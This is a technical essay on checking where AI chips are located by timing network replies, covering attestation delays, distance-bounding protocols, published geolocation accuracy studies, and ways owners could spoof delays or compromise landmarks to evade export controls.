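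Some researchers want to identify chips without a manufacturer's key. Alpay and Alpay measure how long each part of a GPU takes to reach each region of memory, and use the pattern as a physical fingerprint. They found that the pattern is stable for a given chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also proposes fingerprints in place of keys, which could help people who rent a GPU and can't access its attestation functions. But a fingerprint isn't secret, so an owner who has measured it once might be able to send a convincing copy without using the chip.

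### How long signing takes

The round trip, including signing, has to finish within the pass threshold. In Singapore the threshold is 13 ms. An ordinary connection to Kuala Lumpur uses 6 to 8 ms of that, which leaves 5 to 7 ms for the host and the chip combined, compared with about 1 ms in Taipei.

Published attestation times are far longer than this. Schambach and colleagues ran 100 attestations of a server with an H200 and an Intel confidential-computing processor, which took 1.16 seconds on average. The verifier was on the same machine, so none of that was network delay. If a landmark timed the whole procedure and treated it as travel time, the distance bound would be about 174,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the bound would not rule out any location, and even a chip in the next room would fail the location check.

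Subtracting 1.16 seconds as a standard allowance would not fix the test. The times varied with a standard deviation of 31 ms, which corresponds to about 4,700 km. An owner who made the procedure 1% faster could hide an extra 1,740 km, more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. Part of the procedure is ordinary software on the host, so a faster processor or more efficient code might achieve that speedup.

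Signing is only part of the 1.16 seconds, which also covers collecting evidence from both the processor and the GPU, checking it against a policy and returning the verdict. Schambach and colleagues don't give separate times for these stages, but they did time an additional attestation of a tiny program, which the server's processor signs without involving the GPU. That took 14.7 ms on average, including the verifying service's check, and would still add 2,200 km to a distance bound.

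Dedicated security hardware can also be slow. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in computer games, measured how long a trusted platform module (TPM), the security component in many PCs, takes to produce a signed statement. On a machine with Intel's version, the average over 50 runs was 2.1 seconds. IAPS suggests storing an AI chip's key in a TPM "or a similar solution", and the choice of component could matter a great deal if it also has to sign within the timed exchange.

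None of these figures gives the time an H100 needs to sign one number. It could be a few milliseconds or less, which would be short enough for Singapore, or tens of milliseconds, which would be too long for anywhere in the region. Nvidia could easily measure it. The measurement would also show how much time a regulator could safely subtract for signing, which is the shortest time any chip of that model could take, even if overclocked.

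### Taking the signature out of the timed exchange

Brands and Chaum had a better solution in the distance-bounding protocol that they presented in 1993 and published the following year. The device still signs, but only after the timing is over. Applied to a chip and a landmark, the protocol works as follows:

1. The chip chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the landmark a *commitment*, a kind of cryptographic seal. The seal doesn't reveal the bits, but it prevents the chip from changing them later.
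2. The landmark sends one random bit and starts its clock. The chip compares it with the first secret bit and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. This operation is called XOR and takes almost no time.
3. They repeat this for every secret bit, and the landmark times each reply.
4. The chip reveals the secret bits and signs a record of all the bits that it received and sent. The landmark checks the seal, the signature and the times.

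To appear close, a distant chip would have to send each reply before the landmark's bit arrived, so it would have to guess the bit, with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of guessing every bit correctly over 20 rounds is about one in a million. The check doesn't need to allow time for processing, so an owner gains almost nothing from a faster chip.

The original version doesn't suit the internet very well because it requires every reply to arrive in time, and congestion delays some of them. If the landmark kept only the fastest of 20 one-bit replies, a distant chip could send one of them early by guessing the bit, and would be right half the time.

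The landmark could send 128 random bits in one packet, and the chip could XOR them with 128 secret bits and return the result. Nobody could guess the whole challenge, so a single fast reply would be convincing. Protocols for cards and car keys instead use single bits because nanoseconds matter over such short distances. A minimum-size packet takes about 50 nanoseconds to transmit on a 10-gigabit connection, equivalent to an error of roughly 8 metres.

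The chip would need new secret bits for each exchange, because anyone who sees a challenge and its reply can work out the secret. The final signature guards against an attacker who gets the secret early by sending the chip a made-up challenge. The attacker could then answer the real challenge in time, but the chip would sign a record containing the made-up one, and the landmark would detect the mismatch.

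The secret bits must also stay inside the chip's security processor until the timing ends. If the host could read them, it could pass them to a machine next to the landmark. That machine could give the quick replies, and the distant chip could sign afterwards. The quick part therefore can't run on the GPU's general computing cores in their ordinary mode, however fast they are.

Current chips probably have the hardware for such a protocol, but not the firmware. The H100's security processors are programmable and already handle keys and signatures. In the published descriptions, however, the attestation exchange returns only a signed report and has no step for a quick unsigned reply. Neither a regulator nor an owner could add that step, because the H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

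A shared key would also avoid slow signatures. The landmark and the chip would first use the device key to set up a secret that only they hold. The chip could then answer each challenge with a short code calculated from that secret. This normally takes microseconds, and ten microseconds add only 1.5 km to the distance estimate. The H100's GPU System Processor already sets up shared keys with the driver on the host. For a location check, it would have to set them up with the landmark without revealing them to the host.

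### The seven-step proposal

In 2024, IAPS described the cryptography only in outline and left open which keys and protocols to use. Its later implementation outline goes further. It draws on interviews with seven professors, including Ari Juels of Cornell and AbdelRahman Abdou of Carleton University, although they did not write it and it doesn't claim to represent their views. The proposed system has seven steps:

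1. *Set up landmarks.* The operator rents servers from cloud companies, with more of them in countries that import many AI chips and near restricted borders. Servers with direct connections to local internet providers are better than those behind a cloud company's private network, which can add delay.
2. *Calibrate them.* The landmarks ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network.
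3. *Prepare the owner's network.* The owner allows the messages through the firewall. Penalties for failing to respond could come from regulators or, eventually, from the chip itself, which might slow down or stop working.
4. *Authenticate the chip.* The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark using TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. Each side proves its identity, the chip with a certificate issued during manufacture.
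5. *Measure the delay.* The first landmark gives the chip's address to others within range of its claimed location, and each one takes a series of measurements and keeps the shortest.
6. *Estimate the location.* The landmarks convert their times to distances, sign the results and combine them into a region where the chip probably is. The method tolerates some faulty or compromised landmarks.
7. *Repeat and cross-check.* The operator compares results over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Records of the route that messages took, databases of internet addresses and information from internet providers can help to explain an odd result.

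IAPS intends the system for catching smuggled chips, but an exclusion test needs neither the calibration nor the position estimate.

The outline makes no allowance for signing time. It calibrates the system with pings between ordinary servers, which involve no signing. If signing took 5 ms, every honest chip would look several hundred kilometres farther away than a server in the same building. The operator could correct this by including some AI chips at known locations in the calibration, but that would reintroduce the problem of chips that sign faster than average.

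The outline also leaves unclear where the encrypted connection ends. It has the chip open the connection, but says that most AI chips cannot run the protocol and need the host's processor to do it. If the connection ends at the host, the host holds its keys and could answer the timed pings without involving the chip. The chip's certificate would prove that the chip took part when the connection opened, perhaps from much farther away, and the short RTTs would show only that the host was nearby. To prevent this, each timed reply has to depend on a secret that never leaves the chip.

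## How accurate the method is on the real internet

A light-speed test always rejects a chip that is too far away, but it also rejects a chip within the permitted distance if the chip's connection is too slow. Two decades of measurements show how fast ordinary connections are and how precisely landmarks can locate a machine over them.

### Where the extra time goes

Messages on the internet seldom take the shortest route. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and two networks exchange traffic only in places where they have agreed to connect. If the nearest such place for two companies in Kuala Lumpur is Tokyo, a message between their offices travels to Japan and back, even if the offices are next door to each other. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and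 travels 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart.

That detour makes the journey 1.47 times as long, and light takes 1.5 times as long in glass as in a vacuum, so the message takes at least 2.2 times as long as light would on a direct path through a vacuum. This is close to a common rule of thumb that messages cross the internet at about 4/9 of the speed of light, or 133 km per ms. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (2024), Cho, Weinberg and colleagues attribute the figure to a 2006 study by Katz-Bassett and colleagues. Under this rule, each millisecond of RTT corresponds to 67 km.

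The rule describes a fairly good connection, since typical round trips take three to four times as long as light would. Some of the remaining delay occurs when routers hold messages until a busy link is free. The line between a building and its internet provider may also be slow. Cho and colleagues note that slow lines and long detours are common outside Europe and North America, and they cite a finding that one-way times above 30 ms mostly reflect factors other than distance.

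The rule can predict RTTs that are far too low. From Seoul, it predicts 13 ms to Shanghai and 124 ms to Bratislava, but both averaged around 350 ms in IAPS's example. A signal in fibre could travel 35,000 km each way in that time, so the traffic to Shanghai may well have crossed another continent.

Delay can also differ by direction. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) reports a median delay of 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other between two machines 950 km apart, a distance light would cover in about 3 ms. Across 80 pairs of machines, the slower direction took more than twice as long as the faster one in 13% of cases. A landmark that measures only the round-trip time can't separate the two delays, so a slow return path makes a chip look farther away even if the challenge reached it quickly.

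### Replacing the physical limit with a measured one

An operator can make the test easier to pass for chips whose reported location is true by measuring the network's actual speed. The operator knows the distances between landmarks, so it can have them time one another and record the delay at each distance. Constraint-based geolocation, which Gueye and colleagues published in 2004, uses these measurements to draw a line for each landmark that marks the shortest delay seen at each distance. The method then uses that line, instead of the speed of light, to convert an unknown machine's delay into its greatest likely distance from the landmark.

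Cho and colleagues used a simpler version with a single speed for the whole world. They worked out the speed of the quickest message between every pair of their 780 landmarks and took the fastest result, 153 km per ms, as the limit. The choice of speed makes a large difference to the size of the circle, and to how long a chip may take to answer a landmark in Singapore and still pass:

| Assumed speed | Km per ms | Radius for an RTT of 10 ms | Time allowed in Singapore |
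|---|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 300 | 1,500 km | 13.2 ms |
| Light in glass fibre | 200 | 1,000 km | 19.8 ms |
| Cho and colleagues' calibrated limit | 153 | 765 km | 25.8 ms |
| 4/9 rule | 133 | 667 km | about 30 ms |

A chip in Penang, which would only just pass or fail at light speed, has time to spare with the calibrated limit.

The drawback is that the circle now limits how far away the chip can be only if its owner's connection is no better than the best one between landmarks. Suppose an owner in Hainan, the nearest part of China, leases a glass fibre to Singapore. If signing takes no time, the chip can answer within 25.8 ms even if the cable is 30% longer than the straight line, so the owner can pass without microwave towers or hollow-core fibre. With the fibre-speed limit, the cable would have to be perfectly straight.

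Calibration also goes out of date. The 2006 estimate was 133 km per ms. Cho and colleagues got a higher figure in December 2022, which they attribute to better networks. An operator still using the old figure would have drawn every circle 13% too small. Cho and colleagues also excluded hollow-core fibre because it was not yet usable over long distances, but it has since entered commercial service. Calibration changes little within a single day, because the shortest RTTs in any hour were at least 99.5% correlated with those in any other hour.

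A single speed is also a poor fit at short range. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2021) fitted a curve to 1.8 million measurements between 16 servers and 6,042 relays of the anonymity network Tor. They found that messages travel faster and more predictably over long distances than over short ones, probably because fixed delays in equipment make up less of a long journey. This is a problem for an honest chip near a border, which needs a nearby landmark, because its connection will look slowest at that range. The curve is approximate because the relays' positions came from IP address lookups, and Kohls and Diaz removed only the positions that would have required messages to travel faster than light.

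Another approach is to set the time limit just above the slowest reply from honest chips. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over the mobile phone network, warns that every millisecond of slack lets a cheat conceal about 100 km of fibre. In its simulations, a low-delay 5G service reduced the variation in honest replies to 2.60 ms, and the test then caught every attempt to relay the signal over 300 km. These results have not been tested on a real phone network.

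### Tests with ordinary computers

Abdou, a professor whom IAPS later interviewed, and his colleagues designed Client Presence Verification (CPV) to check whether a machine is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks. The landmarks measure the delays among themselves and to the machine. CPV treats these delays as lengths and compares the area of the triangle with the total area of three smaller triangles, each formed by the machine and two of the landmarks. The total equals the area of the large triangle if the machine is inside it, and is greater if the machine is outside.

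CPV doesn't convert delays into distances, so congestion that slows the whole region equally doesn't affect its accuracy. It also estimates the delay in the faster direction, which usually reflects distance better.

In April 2013, the researchers tested CPV on 80 machines in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a shared network for internet research. They used 34 triangles, the largest about the size of Spain, and tested 146 honest location claims and 2,301 false ones. Of the 1,803 false claims that were more than 200 km from the machine's true location, CPV rejected 1,749, or 97%.

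The method also rejected 12% to 13% of honest machines and accepted 7% to 9% of all false claims. Most mistakes involved places near the edge of a triangle. When Abdou and colleagues left out honest machines whose distance from the nearest side was less than a tenth of that side's length, the method rejected only 2% of honest machines and accepted only 1% of false claims. A regulator could get the same benefit by placing landmarks so that each data centre is well inside a triangle.

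These rates are probably optimistic, because Abdou and colleagues knew which machines were inside each triangle and chose the settings that best separated them from the machines outside. A regulator would have to choose the settings before testing the chips.

VerLoc estimates a machine's position instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and it uses no trusted landmarks. Machines in a network measure round-trip times to randomly chosen others and publish the results, and software finds the location that best fits them. Kohls and Diaz tried it on Nym, an anonymous communication network, and analysed 943 machines in Europe. Half of the estimates were within 60 km of the reported location. The mean error was 178 km, nearly three times the median, so a minority of the estimates were very far off. The reported location was the centre of the town the machine's operator had entered, so some of the error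 may have come from those entries.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 machines in 15 European countries, using the delays they had measured. The median error was 103 km, and VerLoc named the right country 92% of the time. It did worst at telling small neighbouring countries apart, mistaking the Netherlands for Belgium 21% of the time and Slovakia for Hungary 18% of the time. If the same overall error rate applied to a register of 100,000 chips with honestly declared locations, the system would put 8,000 in the wrong country.

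### How many landmarks, and where

Adding landmarks improves accuracy mainly by making it more likely that one is close to the target. In VerLoc's simulations, accuracy improved considerably as the number of landmarks rose from 10 to 80, but little after that. On the real network, using 80 landmarks instead of 40 changed the median error by less than half a kilometre. IAPS cites a 2023 method that achieves a median error below 10 km, but only where landmarks are plentiful and well placed.

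Cho and colleagues checked the claimed countries of 559 servers run by VPN companies. These companies route customers' traffic through servers abroad and have a commercial reason to exaggerate how many countries they cover. As landmarks, the researchers used the 780 "anchors" of RIPE Atlas, the measurement network that Alpay and Alpay also used. Anchors are proper servers with good connections, unlike the cheaper probes that volunteers host. The test rejected a claim if any reply came back too soon for the message to have reached the claimed country at 153 km per ms.

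Fourteen randomly chosen landmarks gave the same verdict as all 780 for 90% of the servers, 50 did so for 95%, and 180 for 97.5%. The researchers matched every verdict from the full set using 280 landmarks. They picked the first 100 at random, then added others that were far apart and belonged to different network operators. Using 280 would cut the number of messages from 1.3 million to about 470,000. These percentages measure agreement with the full set, not accuracy, because nobody knew where the servers were.

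With this kind of test, using fewer landmarks can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, because the test accepts a claimed location unless a measurement disproves it. In an exclusion test, a chip fails until a landmark gets a fast enough reply from it, so removing landmarks causes false alarms rather than missed diversions. A regulator that saves money by using fewer landmarks therefore wrongly fails more honest owners' chips, which is safer for enforcement but may be harder to defend politically.

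The existing landmarks are also in the wrong places for export control. Of the 780 anchors, 438 were in Europe, 122 in Asia and 18 in Africa. The good results in Europe are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be in Malaysia or Vietnam.

A landmark is useful only if its registered location is right. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) found probes thousands of kilometres from the locations their operators reported, in some cases for months, and traced how these mistakes caused errors in other location estimates. Cho and colleagues left probes out of their study largely because volunteers can move them without notice. A regulator would avoid much of this problem by running its own landmarks.

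Some larger studies use only existing measurements. RIPE Atlas publishes its results, most of which come from tests it runs automatically. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) uses this archive to check whether the locations in commercial IP databases are consistent with the recorded RTTs. A regulator could screen the declared addresses of data centres in the same way, although the archive covers only the places that probes have already measured.

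### Rented data-centre GPUs

The closest published test to a real location check is the one that Alpay and Alpay carried out in June 2026 on rented machines with data-centre GPUs. They wanted to give customers a way to check where a cloud provider was really running their work, without special access to the machine or a key from the manufacturer. The network part works as follows:

1. RIPE Atlas probes around the world send messages to the machine. The rented machines ignored ordinary pings, so the probes contacted an open TCP port, the kind of connection point that a web server uses.
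2. For each probe, the researchers take the shortest RTT and draw a circle with a radius of 100 km per ms, which assumes fibre speed.
3. They look for the location that fits the most circles, and discard any probe that contradicts the rest.
4. They check the provider's claimed site against the remaining circles, along with a list of false sites, or decoys. A site outside any circle can't be the right one.
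5. They record the identification number of the public measurement, so that anyone can download the same readings and repeat the calculation.

They did this for a machine with a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, and for one with a V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. In an earlier test with a different set-up, a machine in Sofia itself pinged 48 reference points, and 30 answered. The table adds the light-speed radius, and the RTTs for the V100 and Sofia machines were calculated from the published fibre-speed radii.

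| Machine | Landmarks that gave a reading | RTT behind the smallest circle | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at light speed | Estimated location within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169, one discarded | 0.79 ms | 79 km | 118 km | 44 km of claimed site |
| V100 | 167 | 3.0 ms | 298 km | 447 km | 270 km of claimed site |
| Sofia | 30 | 31.7 ms | 3,168 km | 4,750 km | not given |

The 44 km and 270 km figures come from position estimates, and they measure error only if the provider told the truth about its data centre's location. The circles don't depend on that claim.

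The two GPU tests used almost the same number of probes, so the V100's circle was wider because its nearest probe was farther away. Distance alone may not explain the much worse result in Sofia, because networks often give pings low priority and may send them by indirect routes.

In both GPU tests, the measurements ruled out all 11 decoys, but those in the Sofia test were easy to rule out. Alpay and Alpay describe them as spread around the globe, and the least distant, New York, was still 3,158 km outside one of the circles. (They count 11 decoys in that test, but their table lists ten and the real site.) Telling Bulgaria from New York is much easier than telling Taiwan from Fujian. The 79 km circle is the more useful result because it rules out every place outside it, not only the listed decoys.

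The timed replies came from the host server's ordinary network software, which answers messages to an open port without involving the GPU or signing anything. The times therefore leave out any work by the GPU, and a real check would be slower. If signing added 5 ms, the B200's light-speed radius would grow from 118 km to about 870 km. Alpay and Alpay put the GPU's timing fingerprint in the same certificate as the network readings, but the replies didn't depend on the fingerprint.

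The sample is also tiny, and nobody was trying to cheat. Even so, the B200 test shows that existing public probes can sometimes locate a data-centre machine to within a metropolitan region.

### How many honest chips would fail

IAPS guesses that a strict light-speed test might fail more than half of the chips whose locations are reported truthfully, but it bases this guess only on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with ping times.

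Its example of a chip in Tokyo shows how such failures arise. The RTT to Osaka is 9.33 ms and the light-speed threshold is 6.4 ms, so the chip fails even though its claimed location is true. With a landmark in Tokyo, the same chip would probably pass. The guess is therefore believable for a sparse network of landmarks in East Asia, but it doesn't apply to the method in general.

The figure may be too high or too low even for a thin network. IAPS used average ping times in its examples, whereas a real check would keep the shortest of about 20 measurements, which would help honest chips. But pings between servers don't include the time a chip would take to sign its reply.

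The other studies don't settle the matter, because none of them ran this test. CPV's false alarm rates of 2% to 13% come from settings chosen with knowledge of the correct answers. VerLoc gives each machine a confidence score, the share of its measurements that imply a plausible speed, and rejects machines that score below 0.2. In a simulation where 5% of the machines lied about their location, it rejected all the liars and no honest machines. On the real Nym network, about a third of the machines scored below 0.2, even though Kohls and Diaz had loosened the speed limits and didn't expect any deliberate manipulation.

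Some of those operators had probably given the wrong town. The median error for the low-scoring machines was 256 km, compared with 55 km for the rest, which fits either wrong addresses or bad connections. Either way, a regulator that had planned around the simulation would have had hundreds of unexpected failures to investigate.

Repeating the test helps when a temporary queue caused the failure, but not when the traffic always takes a long detour. In the PlanetLab experiment, the false alarm rate among all honest machines fell from about 34% after one round of measurements to 12% after 600. For machines well inside their triangles, it levelled off at around 2% after 10 to 20 rounds. Abdou and colleagues had three machines with exceptionally high delays that they could not explain.

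Chips in the same data centre usually share its internet connection, so they tend to pass or fail together. A bad route could make 10,000 chips fail at once, but a nearer landmark or a more direct route could allow them all to pass.

The penalty also has to allow for occasional failures by compliant chips. *5G CATS* finds that erasing a chip's key after one failed check would disable compliant chips even if the time limit were set at the 99.9th percentile of delay. If compliant chips fail one check in 1,000 and a regulator checks 100,000 of them a day, about 100 a day would lose their keys. The paper instead proposes suspending a chip until it passes a check.

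### Which borders the measurements can resolve

The B200 and V100 tests give a rough idea of what a well-placed landmark and a more distant one can achieve. The table compares their shortest times, 0.79 ms and 3.0 ms, with the light-speed pass threshold for each border. The Seoul distances are great-circle estimates from map coordinates, and the Gdańsk distance is IAPS's figure to the city of Kaliningrad.

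| Landmark | Territory to rule out | Distance | Time allowed | 0.79 ms | 3.0 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | China (Hainan) | 1,975 km | 13.2 ms | passes | passes |
| Tokyo | China (Jilin) | 1,080 km | 7.2 ms | passes | passes |
| Seoul | China (near Dandong) | about 350 km | 2.3 ms | passes | fails |
| Taipei | China (Fujian) | 180 km | 1.2 ms | passes | fails |
| Gdańsk | Russia (Kaliningrad) | about 100 km | 0.67 ms | fails | fails |
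| Seoul | North Korea | about 40 km | 0.27 ms | fails | fails |

The method easily distinguishes Singapore and Malaysia from China, since even the slower connection leaves 10 ms for signing and other delays. This matters because much of the concern about smuggling involves Malaysia. In Tokyo, the slower connection leaves about 4 ms, which may or may not be enough for a chip to sign.

In Seoul and Taipei, the test works only for chips that are close to a landmark and sign very quickly. The B200's time would leave 1.5 ms for signing in Seoul and 0.4 ms in Taipei. A calibrated limit of 153 km per ms would allow 4.6 ms in Seoul, so the slower connection would pass too. But a chip near Dandong could also pass if it had a direct fibre to Seoul up to about 450 km long.

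A position estimate doesn't solve this problem. VerLoc's median error of 60 km is small enough to suggest that a chip is in Taiwan rather than Fujian, but its mean error of 178 km is about the width of the Taiwan Strait. Such an estimate could help investigators decide which data centre to visit first, but it couldn't confirm that a chip is in a permitted location.

With any of the times measured so far, internet timing from Gdańsk cannot rule out that a chip is in Kaliningrad, and timing from Seoul cannot rule out that it is in North Korea. For North Korea, a regulator would have to rely on the country's poor connections, as IAPS does. Timing also cannot enforce a licence that covers only one of two adjoining countries. For example, a strait about a kilometre wide separates Singapore from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, and moving a chip across it would add less than a hundredth of a millisecond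 to a direct round trip.

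## Deliberate delay, fast private links and compromised landmarks

Most tests of location accuracy use machines whose owners don't interfere with the timing. A smuggler has reason to interfere and can do so without breaking any cryptography. He can let the genuine chip sign a genuine challenge, then delay the answer or send it over a faster line than the regulator expected. Someone who controls a landmark can report a made-up time. The signature stays valid in all these cases because it shows which chip answered but not how long the answer took.

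### Added delay

*Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) shows how far an owner could shift a position estimate by delaying answers. The attack is on constraint-based geolocation, which estimates a machine's position as the centre of the area where the landmarks' calibrated circles overlap. The attacker knows where the landmarks are and delays the answer to each one by a different amount, so that the machine appears to be at a chosen false location.

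Delay can make a circle larger but not smaller. An owner can therefore add delay to imitate a location farther from a landmark than the true one, but not a closer one, because the landmark would have to receive its answer sooner. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* (Roeschlin, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an owner acting alone can imitate a false location perfectly only if no landmark is closer to the false location than to the true one.

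Gill and colleagues simulated the attack with delays measured among 50 PlanetLab machines. Each machine was the target in turn, with the other 49 as landmarks, and the attacker tried to make it appear to be in 50 false locations, for a total of 2,500 attempts. When the false location was in North America, the estimated location was a median of 1,143 km away from it. The median fell to 671 km if the attacker also knew how the landmarks converted delay into distance. Making a machine appear to be in another country was easier than making it appear to be in a particular city. For the three targets in Canada, the attacker made them appear to be in the United States in 65% of attempts, or 89% when it knew how the landmarks converted delay into distance.

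The attack can be detected in some cases because larger circles have a larger overlap. In North America, the overlap normally covered about 100,000 km². Gill and colleagues considered a rule that discards any result with an overlap above 1,000,000 km². Under that rule, 36% of all attempts went undetected, rising to 74% for attempts to shift the machine's apparent location by less than 1,000 km.

IAPS summarises this as an ability to shift the location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection, but 1,000 km is how far the attacker tried to shift the estimate, not how far it moved. The median miss was about 0.7 km for each kilometre attempted, so an attacker trying to shift the estimate by 800 km would typically leave it about 560 km from the intended place. Knowing the calibration made the attack more accurate but easier to detect, because the rule then discarded 83% of the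 results.

A stricter limit on the overlap would catch more of these attempts. It would also reject more machines that have honest owners but poor connections, and the size of the overlap doesn't show whether the owner or the network caused the delay.

Some newer methods report much smaller errors against dishonest providers. *GeoFINDR* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 22.1 km when a cloud provider lies about a machine's location, but the lie doesn't by itself change the timings. *GeoFINDR* finds landmarks whose delays resemble the machine's and places the machine at their centre, so an owner who altered the delays could change which landmarks it selects.

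### Gdańsk and Kaliningrad

IAPS's example of a chip registered in Gdańsk but located in Kaliningrad shows how little delay an owner may need. The 100 km between the cities adds about 1 ms to a round trip in ordinary fibre, which is less than the normal variation between connections. If the only landmarks were in Vilnius and Riga, which are nearer to Kaliningrad than to Gdańsk, the owner could imitate Gdańsk exactly. The owner could also delay every answer by the same few milliseconds, which would widen the estimated region until it covered both cities.

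Whether this deceives the regulator depends on what the regulator needs to establish. According to IAPS, Gondree and Peterson argue that added delay doesn't defeat their method, because they only check that the claimed location lies within the estimated region. A region that covers both Gdańsk and Kaliningrad would satisfy that check, but an export control officer couldn't tell from it which side of the border the chip is on.

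An exclusion test with a fixed threshold doesn't have this weakness, because any delay the owner adds moves a chip in Kaliningrad further from passing. The owner gains nothing by knowing the threshold or the landmark's location. But a chip that really was in Gdańsk, with no added delay, would almost certainly fail too, so the test isn't much use there.

Over longer distances, a landmark near the claimed location is enough to expose a false claim despite added delay. IAPS suggests that an owner in South Africa whose chips were registered in Canada would have to delay replies to some landmarks more than others, because a uniform delay large enough to make both countries plausible would look highly suspicious. But even selective delay would fail against a landmark in Toronto. Johannesburg is more than 13,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 86 ms, while a chip in Toronto could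 reply in a few milliseconds.

This is one reason why IAPS wants a central register of chips and their declared locations. A smuggler who can disguise a move of only a few hundred kilometres needs chips registered within that distance of their real destination. A smuggler supplying Kaliningrad, for example, would have to obtain chips through Poland or Lithuania rather than through a shell company in Brazil.

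### Private links faster than the internet

An owner can avoid many of the internet's detours and queues by leasing *dark fibre*, which is cable that a network company has laid but isn't using. The owner connects their own equipment at each end and doesn't share the line with anyone. The chip's reply then arrives sooner than the regulator's model of normal delay predicts, so the chip appears closer to the landmark than it is.

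Gondree and Peterson's method assumes that no fast private link exists, and they acknowledged that "providers renting dark fiber may undermine such an assumption". IAPS found that other authors usually make the same assumption without stating it. As a result, IAPS found no published calculation of how much time an owner could save with such a link or how far that would shift the estimated location.

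The effect of faster answers on a position estimate depends on where the landmarks are. If they surround the chip evenly, faster answers shrink all the circles and narrow the estimate around the chip's true location, which is the opposite of what a smuggler wants. But landmarks tend to cluster, and IAPS expects faster answers to pull the estimate towards the largest cluster. The smaller circles would also make the wrong estimate look more precise, so a rule that discards imprecise results, which works against added delay, would not catch this attack.

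IAPS estimates that a single strand of dark fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. It puts the total for a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk at $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which implies a cable of 78 miles (about 125 km) rather than the 100 km it uses elsewhere. These figures are rough, and IAPS adds that many likely adversaries already have access to such lines, so the extra traffic would cost them almost nothing.

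At the same rates, leasing a line from Hainan to deceive a landmark in Singapore, about 1,230 miles away in a straight line, would cost between $123,000 and $1.8 million a month, although undersea cable may be priced quite differently. The messages are so short that one line can carry them for any number of chips. Spread over 10,000 chips, the cost would be $12 to $184 per chip per month. The price of the lease might deter someone with a few servers, but probably not the operator of a large cluster.

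Radio and laser links can be faster still, though IAPS doubts they would always be worthwhile, because converting the signal from fibre to radio and back takes time. None of these links can defeat a threshold based on the speed of light.

### Choosing the threshold

A calibrated threshold passes more honest chips than a light-speed one, but it can also pass a smuggled chip on a fast private line. In Gdańsk, Cho and colleagues' calibrated speed of 153 km per ms would allow a chip 1.31 ms to answer, instead of 0.67 ms at light speed. An honest chip with a 0.79 ms round trip, as good as the one to Alpay and Alpay's B200 machine, would then pass if it signed within half a millisecond. But a signal can travel 125 km of fibre and back in 1.25 ms, so a chip in Kaliningrad could also pass if it signed almost instantly.

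*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) measured one side of this trade-off on a larger scale. The researchers built a system for checking where participants in a blockchain network are. It calculates an *uncertainty* for each machine, the farthest the machine could be from its claimed location, and accepts the claim if this distance is below 1,000 km. They tested 450 machines in the United States, using 450 landmarks and several ways of converting delay into distance. The table adds a conversion using the speed of light in a vacuum, which they did not test.

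| Conversion from delay to distance | Honest machines accepted | Link that could beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to measured delays | 95% | Private fibre more direct than the routes in the calibration |
| Straight line fitted to measured delays | about 85% | Private fibre, but it must be faster |
| Speed of light in fibre | 67% | Microwave or hollow-core fibre |
| Speed of light in a vacuum | Not tested | None |

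Changing from the fitted curve to fibre speed raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 33%. Using vacuum speed makes every circle 50% wider than using fibre speed, so it would reject even more honest machines. This lends some support to IAPS's guess that more than half might fail, although a 1,000 km limit around a claimed address isn't the same as an exclusion test at a particular border.

Sheng and colleagues also tested false claims that 206 machines in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba were on the US mainland. The fitted curve gave every machine an uncertainty above the 1,000 km limit, so the system rejected all the claims. Raising the limit to 1,500 km cut false alarms from 5% to 2% but let about 10% of the false claims through. The machines used ordinary connections, so the results don't show how the fitted curve would perform against an owner who had leased a line to beat it.

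The argument for using light speed is that false alarms are easier to correct than missed diversions. The regulator learns of every false alarm, and an honest owner has good reason to help resolve it with a better connection or an inspection. After a missed diversion, the regulator has a signed record that wrongly places the chip in a permitted country, and no reason to look further.

The choice of threshold matters for a chip in Penang or Taichung, but hardly at all for one in Kuala Lumpur. A regulator could give a full pass only to chips that meet the light-speed threshold, and treat those that meet only the calibrated one as unresolved but low priority. It could then place new landmarks where there are the most unresolved chips. Under this arrangement, a chip in Hainan that used a private line to meet the calibrated threshold would remain unresolved and would not receive a full pass.

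### Landmarks that report false times

Everything so far assumes that landmarks report what they measured. Landmarks are ordinary servers, and someone who takes one over can make it falsely report that a chip in Shenzhen answered in 2 ms. This attack can defeat even a light-speed test, because the reported time doesn't have to be a real measurement. The chip's signature doesn't help, because the chip signs the challenge but can't confirm when the landmark sent it.

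A position estimate combines many landmarks, so one false report may not change it much. But according to IAPS, *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who controls a third of the landmarks can shift the estimated location by about 700 km, roughly the distance from Shanghai to Taipei. The paper describes a system for checking where a cloud provider keeps backup copies of data.

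An exclusion test can be more fragile, because one fast answer is enough to pass. The regulator can fix this by requiring several landmarks to pass the same chip. If it believes an attacker might control up to two landmarks, it can require three passes, so that at least one comes from an honest landmark. Landmarks that report falsely long times are less of a problem, because they can withhold a pass but can't stop other landmarks from granting one.

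Roeschlin and colleagues used round-trip times among 152 real machines to simulate a network in which participants check one another's locations. One participant lied about its location and four others submitted false times to support it. The lie was hardest to detect when these four were close to the false location, and they made little difference when they were near the true one. For chips, this means the landmarks nearest a claimed data centre need the most protection.

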